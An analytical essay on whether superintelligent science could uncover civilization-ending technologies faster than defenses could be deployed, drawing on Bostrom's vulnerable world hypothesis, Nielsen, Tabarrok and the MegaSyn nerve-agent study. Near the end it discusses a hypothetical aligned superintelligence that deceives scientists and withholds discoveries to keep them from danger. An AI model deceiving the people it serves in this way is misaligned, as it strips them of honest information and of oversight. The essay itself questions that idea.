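# Superintelligent Science as a Source of New Existential Hazards

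## The question and the assumptions behind it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research. Most writing about its dangers concerns the possibility that it would pursue goals people don't share and be able to achieve them. Even a superintelligence with the right goals could be dangerous, because research occasionally uncovers ways to kill very large numbers of people. A superintelligence could do a century's worth of research in a few years, and that research, or research by other people with similar systems, might produce a technology able to destroy civilization. The question is whether such dangers would appear faster than anyone could build defenses against them.

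Drug design already offers a small example. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses a program called MegaSyn to invent new molecules. Machine learning models score each candidate, adding points for predicted action on a disease target and subtracting them for predicted toxicity. A Swiss government laboratory asked the company for a talk on how people might misuse such tools. To prepare it, the company's scientists reversed the sign on toxicity, so that more poisonous molecules scored higher, and steered the program toward compounds like the nerve agent VX. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules within the scientists' chosen threshold. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, though the training data contained none of these nerve agents. Many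 of the others were new and predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American, for *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before."

This was a long way from a weapon. Nobody synthesized or tested any of the toxic molecules, as Stańczak and Niazi (2026) note in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. The security scholar Margaret Kosal similarly points out in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that making an unfamiliar compound, and handling it safely until someone deploys it, takes real chemical skill, which a list of structures doesn't provide. Still, chemists can use the same models to find poisons that they use to avoid them. A medicine also has to pass trials and reach patients before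 it does any good, whereas a poison works whether or not an antidote exists.

### Terms

An aligned superintelligence is one that reliably pursues what the people it serves intend. A protector is an aligned superintelligence tasked with keeping humanity safe from catastrophe. Neither is all-knowing. In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence (ASI), the quantum computing researcher Michael Nielsen (2025) points out that such systems would still be limited by physics, biology, economics and the difficulty of some computations.

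An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A plague that killed a billion people but let the survivors rebuild would not be one. Nielsen still treats lesser disasters together with existential ones, because war and failing infrastructure could turn a lesser disaster into an existential one.

A technology explosion is a period in which AI research labor makes technology advance many times faster than before. The term comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which uses a century of progress within a decade as its benchmark.

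The exposure window is the time between when a hazard can first do harm and when a working defense is in place. If the defense comes first, the window is zero. A defense is in place only once it has been deployed, so a vaccine formula alone does not count.

### The argument in six steps

1. Some technologies that could destroy civilization remain to be found.
2. Research, if it continues, will reach at least some of them.
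3. Superintelligence brings them sooner and closer together.
4. Some defenses cannot speed up as much as discovery does.
5. Nobody can recognize some of the hazards in time to prepare.
6. So even a well-meaning protector may be too late.

Denying premise 1 means holding that the world is friendly, meaning that nature contains no easy way to wreck a civilization beyond those people already know and have so far contained. Logic can't settle whether this is true. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) treats it as an empirical question about the structure of reality, and would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. No one can know what the urn holds before drawing. A proposed treaty,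 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much more confident. It calls it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against, which is a strong claim about undiscovered technology. Nielsen shares the worry but grants that nobody yet knows of a "recipe for ruin," meaning something cheap and easy to make that could end humanity.

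Someone might reject premise 2 because they think society can avoid the dangerous discoveries, or that the space of possible inventions is so large that no one will find them. This objection has some merit. Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never exist, however hard anyone looks, so the ideas and institutions that guide the search matter. But he also thinks deep understanding is inherently dual use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how physicists could have had the benefits without the weapons. A superintelligence also would not have to keep to the paths that human scientists favor. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI and discovery, describes the hypothesis that scientific communities overlook whole directions because they lack the concepts or combinations of methods to notice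 them, and suggests that AI could open these up. If so, AI would also bring within reach some hazards that humans would have missed for centuries.

Premise 3 fails if research depends mostly on slow experiments and scarce equipment, because faster thinking would then speed it up only slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider that objection and still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Hazards that arrive "closer together," and not only "sooner," are harder to handle. Governments and factories can respond to ten hazards one at a time over fifty years, but if all ten arrive within five years, the responses will need the same factories and officials at once.

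The argument depends heavily on premise 4, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at today's pace researchers see a dangerous technology coming ten years ahead, and that a defense takes four years to design and four more to manufacture and install. The defense is ready two years before the technology arrives. If research runs ten times faster, the warning shrinks to one year and the design work to about five months. But if manufacture and installation still take four years, the exposure window is about three years and five months. If they also speed up tenfold, the defense is again early, by about ten weeks.

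Denying premise 4 means claiming that everything relevant accelerates equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the same history would then happen faster, but they don't expect uniform acceleration because people and institutions are hard to speed up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years. Computer security offers a present-day analogue. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organizations in which AI finds software flaws faster than staff can test, deploy and verify the repairs. This is a simulation, but vaccines are far harder to distribute than software patches, so their lag could be even worse. But the model also includes segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. An organization can do that before it knows what the flaw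 will be, so this defense doesn't have to keep pace with discovery.

The objection to premise 5 is that a mind far beyond ours would foresee the hazards. The usual counterexamples are human failures. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would be inert. Nielsen uses the episode to illustrate dangers latent in nature, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might well have measured the reaction or calculated it correctly. Supporting premise 5 requires an example of a hazard that better reasoning would also miss. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) comes closer with a hypothetical in which an AI helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but then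 a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous. The relevant fact may not have existed when the AI did the work. A careful system could still have given some weight to the possibility, so the example mainly shows that the AI could not have been certain the work was safe, rather than that it could not have been cautious.

The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that at least one technology either combines a surprise hazard with a slow defense or is so destructive on first use that no later remedy would help. The premises don't establish this, because they cover only *some* defenses that are slow (premise 4) and *some* hazards that come as a surprise (premise 5), and these might involve different technologies. A slow defense is not a problem if everyone saw the danger coming decades earlier, and a surprise matters less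 if the remedy takes a week.

### Why alignment does not settle the matter

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that nothing else matters if superintelligence is misaligned, and that people can hand it their remaining problems if it is aligned. They argue that some problems arise before there is a system able to solve them, and that some solutions have long lead times that no amount of intelligence can remove.

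A more basic reason is that alignment describes what a system is trying to do, and intentions do not determine an experiment's outcome. As Nielsen observes, the inventors of leaded gasoline, asbestos products and CFCs meant to help people. An aligned superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes than they did, but because of its knowledge and care rather than its good intentions. Großmann likewise holds that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, so harm alone does not prove misalignment.

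Good intentions also give researchers little control over a result once other people have it. Ekins and his colleagues on the VX study withheld details of their method and had the Swiss laboratory review the text before they submitted it. Ekins later said that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. But the paper still had to disclose that the software resembled open-source programs already in circulation. The idea of reversing the sign was much of what a competent reader lacked, and the paper could not be published without it.

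Success at alignment might even make things worse in one respect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments, companies and the public could become complacent if alignment appears to have worked. Its warning is about systems that may not stay aligned, but complacency would also weaken preparations against dangerous technology, because these depend on people paying for protection against harms that have not happened.

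### The protector's research and everyone else's

The protector's own research is the easier of two problems because the protector chooses what to study and in what order. It can build a defense before it investigates the corresponding threat, start with small experiments, keep results to itself, or leave a subject alone. It can still fail through ignorance, by taking a step that looks safe but isn't. The argument in this case therefore depends mostly on premise 5, which concerns recognizing hazards. Premise 2 is at its weakest here, because a single cautious researcher can decline to pursue a line of research.

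When other people do the research, the protector may understand a hazard perfectly and still have no authority over the laboratory that is about to produce it. Nielsen expects many groups to want unrestricted systems, among them militaries, open-source developers and people who value truth without limits. Restrictions built into the systems may not stop these groups for long. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes, excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. They acknowledged that further training might undo this precaution, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. In a separate study, a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on additional training to make a language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

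In biology, a small change of purpose can make a useful AI model dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article on reviewing biological models before their release, gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against an influenza protein. A user could apply the same model to help a virus bind more strongly to human cells.

Nielsen goes further and calls a powerful, stably aligned AI an oxymoron, comparing the project to making matches "safe" for fire. That seems too strong as a claim about one system, but it is hard to dismiss for a world with many. Unless one organization with aligned superintelligence becomes totally dominant, he expects other parties to build such systems too, and some of their intentions to conflict. He thinks that would probably end in disaster without forms of governance that hardly exist today.

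The two problems also make each other worse. Others can use what the protector publishes, but if it avoids a dangerous field altogether, it learns less about how to defend against people who work in it.

### The case on the other side

The same intelligence that finds hazards also designs defenses, so counting only the hazards assumes the conclusion. What Nielsen considers the best skeptical reply to his position is that humanity has always allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they came up, and this time it would have superintelligence to help. For every invention like leaded gasoline, there are thousands whose early problems institutions largely overcame. The ozone hole, for example, led to the Montreal Protocol. If someone in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would probably have predicted ruin and would not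 have thought of the rule of law as a safeguard.

Many defenses also work against threats that no one has identified. As of 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including building codes and alarms that do not depend on knowing what will catch fire. Against engineered disease, MacAskill and Moorhouse list germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. A protector could start on all of these on its first day, which weakens premise 5 considerably, at least for germs. Wide access to capable AI may also speed up countermeasures. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) weighs this possible benefit against the risk that dangerous knowledge cannot be called back once it spreads.

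Nielsen answers that responding to problems as they arise works only while capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligent help would let institutions adapt fast enough. No past case settles this, because no past society had such help.

Stopping research would leave today's dangers in place. The world still has enough nuclear warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people, and Nielsen notes that on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Natural pandemics would also continue; the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they decline to say that fast progress is worse than progress at the ordinary pace. A protector that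 gave up research to avoid new hazards would still have to deal with the warheads, using only the defenses that exist now.

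## How an invention can endanger civilization by default

Nobody can inspect technologies that don't exist yet, so much of the debate about them uses a metaphor in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) says that most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and a fair number have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that people chose their inventions with much care. He also points out that humanity has no way to put a ball back.

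### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics so that a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. He had gone for a walk, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine." An actual bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make.

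Szilard would have wanted to keep the idea secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread it. A government that believed him could shut down physics departments, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Physicists abroad would find the method independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all batteries and glass. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon many cities, live without electricity and face execution for owning the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more. Survivors would still remember the method, or rediscover it, and could use it once they could make glass and electric current again.

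Nuclear weapons are rare mainly because fissile material is hard to get, and nobody in 1933 could have counted on that difficulty. Expensive energy is not the obstacle. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity, and that an American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton, including research.

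### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which describes today's world, has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
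2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

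Bostrom also mentions a stricter version, in which the result is an existential catastrophe. He sets the lower bar because he wants to know when mass surveillance or a world government would be worth having, and the occasional destruction of whole regions might be reason enough. The stricter version is the one that matters for whether a protector could come too late, and it is harder to support. Easy nukes would soon meet the lower bar, but they would meet the higher one only if they killed everyone or if every recovery failed once people relearned how to make glass and batteries.

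Bostrom regards it as an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. "By default" means that a black ball destroys a civilization that carries on as it is. An aligned superintelligence might change how civilization runs, though how much that would help depends on the kind of vulnerability.

### Four kinds of vulnerability, and what a protector could do about them

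Easy nukes are an example of Type 1, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to last a few years. Nielsen describes a group with such aims, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

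A protector could remove most Type 1 vulnerabilities, but it would need powers that no government has, and giving advice would not be enough. Bostrom imagines, for example, everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. If the cost of this monitoring fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global economic output.

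In Type 2a, the danger comes from powerful actors, usually states, that have strong reasons to strike. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike." From the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because each had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through fairly well, and mutual fear could have started the war. Alignment alone does not solve this problem, because two rival governments could each have a superintelligence that serves it faithfully and still have reason to fear the other's first move. The danger goes away only if a single protector can inspect both sides and enforce disarmament.

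Type 2b needs no powerful actor, because the damage comes from very many people who each gain a little by doing something slightly harmful. Bostrom imagines "worse global warming," with a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. A protector looks most useful against this type. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world into an action that ruins everyone if that many people take it. If he is right, a harmless substitute that is slightly cheaper would remove most of the temptation, and finding cheap substitutes is ordinary research. Emissions also take time to build up, so a few cheats don't matter.

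Bostrom calls the last type "Type 0" because it requires no ill-intentioned people. In his "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who analyzed the possibility judged the chance negligible, but he worries that such an analysis could contain a hidden mistake. He reserves Type 0 for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have decided to go ahead. If people know of a real danger but run the risk because a rival might get there first, the case is closer to Type 2a. The Manhattan Project might have been such a case if its scientists had thought a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By this definition of Type 0, more goodwill or coordination would not prevent the disaster. Even a protector with complete authority over the world would face Type 0 vulnerabilities,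 and could rely only on knowing more and being willing to wait.

### How destructive a new technology might be

Nobody knows how powerful an undiscovered weapon would be, so Bostrom suggests spreading one's guesses evenly over orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution). If a new technology made it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he would treat it as roughly equally likely that this person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

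This limits how much a policy can lower the risk by reducing the number of would-be destroyers. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would use such a weapon if they could. They will succeed if devastating civilization takes 1,000 people or fewer, a range of three orders of magnitude. Talking half of them out of it helps only if it takes between 501 and 1,000 people, which is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Halving the number of dangerous people therefore cuts the risk by only a tenth, or by a twentieth if there are a million of them to begin with. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5 or 10 percent.

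The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule itself produces people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A state that watches everyone to catch such people may create more of them, and then increase its surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, though a character in a novel is weak evidence for it. But by the same arithmetic, if halving the apocalyptic residual removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk, doubling it adds only about as much.

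The log-uniform assumption reflects ignorance, and it looks weakest at the top of the scale. Going from a billion deaths to eight billion is less than one order of magnitude, so it is a smaller step on this scale than going from a hundred million to a billion. But it might be much harder in practice, because a weapon that kills everyone has to reach remote islands, submarines and people who have had time to hide. Giving "everyone" the same weight as "a hundred million" is therefore probably too pessimistic for the existential version of the hypothesis, except perhaps for weapons that spread by themselves.

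### Counting the draws

In the simplest urn model, every draw has the same chance *p* of being black, whatever came before. The chance of at least one black ball in *n* draws is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent, 100 draws carry a 9.5 percent risk and 1,000 draws carry a 63 percent risk. The formula doesn't include time, so a civilization that makes 1,000 draws in a decade runs the same total risk as one that makes them over a millennium, but faces it sooner.

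Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is too simple and suggests changes. The balls might have textures that correlate with their colors, giving people clues before they draw. Strings might tie some balls together, so that pulling out one drags out others. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of "scuffling prospectors" after gold, glory and citations.

Some of these repairs make a protector's task easier and others make it harder. Textures help because the protector can avoid balls that feel wrong. Strings mean that avoiding a black ball may require giving up the white ones tied to it. With many hands, nearly everyone has to show restraint. If each of 100 laboratories has an independent 3 percent chance of drawing a particular ball, the chance that at least one will draw it is 95 percent.

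Ćirković complains that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then relies on policing for protection, when it would make more sense to first examine which inventions are possible. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the technology trees in strategy games, that shows which inventions lead to which and where the dangers lie. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know the specification of every part but does know which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. The comparison is too favorable to the proposal, because a mechanic has seen many broken cars and nobody has seen a branch of technology that ended in extinction. A superintelligence might still draw a far better map than people could. But a better map would also be more useful to a malicious reader looking for dangerous technologies, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment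 can raise risk in this way.

### Defenses are balls too

The simple urn model also leaves out the possibility of one ball neutralizing another. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In the easy-nukes world, the dangerous period begins with the discovery and ends when some later technology makes it affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible, the period may never end. Nielsen adds that a ball's color depends on circumstances. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials and fire brigades, and whether a virus starts a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

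In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok uses this point to argue for unrestrained science. If every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn, he argues, drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing them one at a time, because the danger and its antidote may come out together. Drawing faster also helps, since it shortens the wait for an antidote that comes late. In his simplest case, the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, while drawing both at once gives none.

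The effect looks much bigger with only two balls than it usually would be. If the same pair is in an urn with 98 harmless balls, drawing one at a time still brings out the black ball before its antidote half the time. Drawing ten at a time lowers that to about 45 percent, and drawing fifty at a time to about 25 percent. So drawing several at once helps a lot only when each draw takes a large share of the balls. A technology explosion might come closer to that than ordinary science does, which is a point in Tabarrok's favor.

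Readers who discussed *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out a more serious problem, which is that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. One reader asked whether people would feel safe if humanity learned every possible technology tomorrow. Tabarrok replied that something should count as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even when both arrive together. For example, a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine that costs $1 per dose.

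That reply makes the argument true by definition, but leaves open whether every black ball has such a good antidote. Tabarrok thinks it does, mainly because white balls are so much more common. He puts the ratio of black to white at no more than about one in 500 million. But if each of the next 500 million draws had that chance of being black, the total risk of drawing a black ball would again be 63 percent, and there might be no fast defense against it among the many white balls. Bostrom allows for vulnerabilities in which destruction keeps its advantage even at technological maturity, when people have nearly every physically possible capability.

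Tabarrok also objects to worldwide surveillance because states have done most of the killing on this scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A global police state with no rivals could do worse. Forum readers protested that Tabarrok makes Bostrom sound like an advocate of measures he mostly analyzes, and Bostrom does warn about what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." Assuming an aligned protector only weakens the objection, because the surveillance of a protector serving a government that wants to stay in power could be much like what Tabarrok fears.

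### What a record without black balls shows

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018). Many people in technology say that guns, germs, hacking and so on let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this trend for any of these harms. He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worried that extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, and thought that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger governance should look as hard for new drawbacks.

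This is a problem for anyone who says that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, who claims only that a devastating capability will arrive at some point, and whose other types of vulnerability involve states, whole populations or no malice at all. A flat trend also doesn't rule out a jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and advised President Truman, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen observes that it sounds absurd, to someone who doesn't know nuclear physics, that bringing two inert lumps of metal together quickly could destroy a city.

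Nielsen invents a planet to show how a long period without catastrophe could end. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers most fires, and its sand consists of magnesium grains thinly coated with oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the fire might consume everything in its path. The idea would seem ridiculous to the inhabitants until they understood a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen admits that he has made only basic checks on whether this would work. The story is weak evidence about Earth, but it helps answer the argument that anything so easy would already have happened by accident. New arrangements of matter arise very slowly by chance, whereas someone who understands the chemistry can produce the dangerous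 one almost directly.

Humanity's survival is also hard to learn from because only survivors can inspect the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all civilizations have urns with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per draw, and the other half have urns with a 1 percent chance. After 250 draws, about 78 percent of the safer civilizations and 8 percent of the others survive. Survivors of both kinds have the same record, in which no draw has caused extinction. People who regard their civilization as a random pick from the survivors should put only a 9 percent chance on having the dangerous urn, because so few civilizations with such urns last that long. People who think their survival is not evidence either way, since they could not have observed anything else, will stay at 50 percent. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct.

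This difficulty applies fully only to extinction. Most people would survive a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, so the absence of such a disaster is ordinary evidence that inventions that cause one are uncommon. Survivors can also study near misses. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on nuclear close calls, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. People can also study other societies. Bostrom knows of no human civilization that its own inventions destroyed, although some local cultures may have brought about their own collapse. That is mildly reassuring, but early societies had few inventions that could have killed everyone even in their own region.

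Even taken at face value, the record may cover fewer draws than are still to come. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* draws without a black ball, it puts the chance of at least one in the next *m* draws at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each year is a draw and the count starts with farming, about 10,000 years ago, the risk for the next century is 1 percent. If the count starts 250 years ago, the risk is 28 percent. These estimates deserve little trust because they depend so much on an arbitrary starting date. The rule is also pessimistic, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. But it shows why a technology explosion makes past safety less reassuring. If the next decade held as many draws as all of history, the rule would put the risk at about 50 percent.

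More data may never settle the question. Tabarrok thinks statistics can't decide it until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. Nielsen notes that even an invention that wiped everyone out would not prove that the outcome was nearly inevitable. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which roughly holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He suspects that people choose among the many positions between the two largely by professional background, since physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce wildly unexpected effects and economists mostly haven't.

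### Nielsen's argument about the power of science

In his 2025 essay on superintelligence, Nielsen uses the vulnerable world hypothesis to question how much alignment can achieve. He says the danger lies in the power that a deep understanding of nature confers, no matter who holds it. If superintelligence makes far more destructive power available than exists today, civilization is in trouble whether or not humans control the machines, so the danger remains even if rogue AI is implausible or can be prevented. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is more extreme than anything Bostrom requires, because it has to be cheap and easy. Sandberg's figures on lethality per dollar are therefore stronger evidence against Nielsen's argument than against Bostrom's.

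He expects unrestricted systems to appear alongside aligned ones, partly because they will always be easier to build. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, and success can be checked against nature. It is harder to specify which truths a system should withhold, because people disagree about that and change their minds.

His most controversial claim is that work on alignment can increase the danger. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race toward superintelligence. He argues that companies will keep paying for alignment because it improves their products, while too little money goes to institutions and defenses outside those companies. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is probably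 necessary for reaching the Olympics but does harm if the swimmer trains nothing else. Much of this argument concerns where researchers should put their effort now and will no longer apply once an aligned superintelligence exists, but his point about power still will.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that the world may be heading for a singleton, a single system in control of everything, in which case alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, though he granted that the issue is very complicated. Byrnes's argument seems stronger for most of Bostrom's types of vulnerability, because a singleton would have no rivals and could police individuals and ban harmful products. But it would still be exposed to accidents that nobody foresaw.

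One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning AI to a principle such as never developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. This reader argued that people have often seen dangers early. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction well before anyone discovered fission, and biologists are already warning about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has made yet. Such a principle might restrain the aligned AI's own research, but not anyone else's. These examples are also all hazards that somebody foresaw, whereas the inventors of CFCs would have seen no conflict with the principle. Another reader thought the defenses Nielsen favors could only delay the danger, and that only an aligned superintelligence would be stable in the long run. This reader expected that the superintelligence would have to dissolve existing institutions, and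 that they would resist.

Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) accepts that deep knowledge is dual use and considers how a superintelligence that cared about human welfare would handle it. If a discovery could lead to mass death, the superintelligence might refuse to share it, and might even deceive scientists to make them less likely to find it. People would still believe they were making progress while the machine looked after them like pets. This might keep humans from making many discoveries that could devastate civilization. But a system that deceives the people it serves is aligned only in a strained sense, unless they asked it to deceive them. And if the arrangement lasted forever, some people would say that humanity had permanently lost its prospects, which is what the system was supposed to prevent.

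## Whether a dangerous discovery can be skipped or postponed

If some possible inventions would destroy civilization, whether people could avoid making them forever depends on what *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease," then "all important basic capabilities ..."

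Bostrom reasons that researchers who neglect the direct route to a capability may reach it by an indirect one. General progress in instruments and understanding also makes the neglected route easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions therefore affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it eventually does. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the piles grow first, but the whole box fills up if they keep pouring.

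The comparison has no time limit, so it still holds if a discovery is delayed by ten thousand years. It also assumes that nobody blocks off an area of research. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, which is the outcome that anyone who wants to skip a dangerous discovery is hoping for.

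### What the conjecture covers

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows. That version is almost certainly false, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to put fifty parts in a row using 100 kinds of parts, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg agrees that nobody will ever build some fairly simple machines, but he finds this uninteresting and cares about whether an advanced civilization could achieve any significant capability it needed or wanted.

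"Important" can mean consequential or wanted. A cheap way to kill everyone would be consequential, but hardly anyone wants one, and the conjecture depends on somebody eventually making the effort to develop it. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have worked simply because so few people want it. The conjecture is therefore weakest for capabilities that are useful only for destruction, and strongest for dangers that come with something useful.

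"Basic" suggests broad abilities, such as writing a genome to order, rather than particular products, such as one lethal virus. The conjecture could therefore be true even if nobody ever found that virus, but someone who can write any genome may need little further work to produce it.

A technology, including a defense, is "possible" if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. If a weapon has a possible defense, people will eventually obtain it unless the weapon destroys them first, but more research won't produce a defense that is impossible.

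The condition that research continues could fail if civilization collapsed, or if a very stable government used surveillance to preserve the status quo. Bostrom considers both kinds of future, but elsewhere he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A ban on a single field would still meet the condition, because research in other fields would continue.

### Knowing, building and using

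Long periods can separate knowing that something is possible, knowing how to do it, building it, and using it widely. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers completed most of it only by 1991. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made it. Knowledge can also become public before anyone sees its use. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

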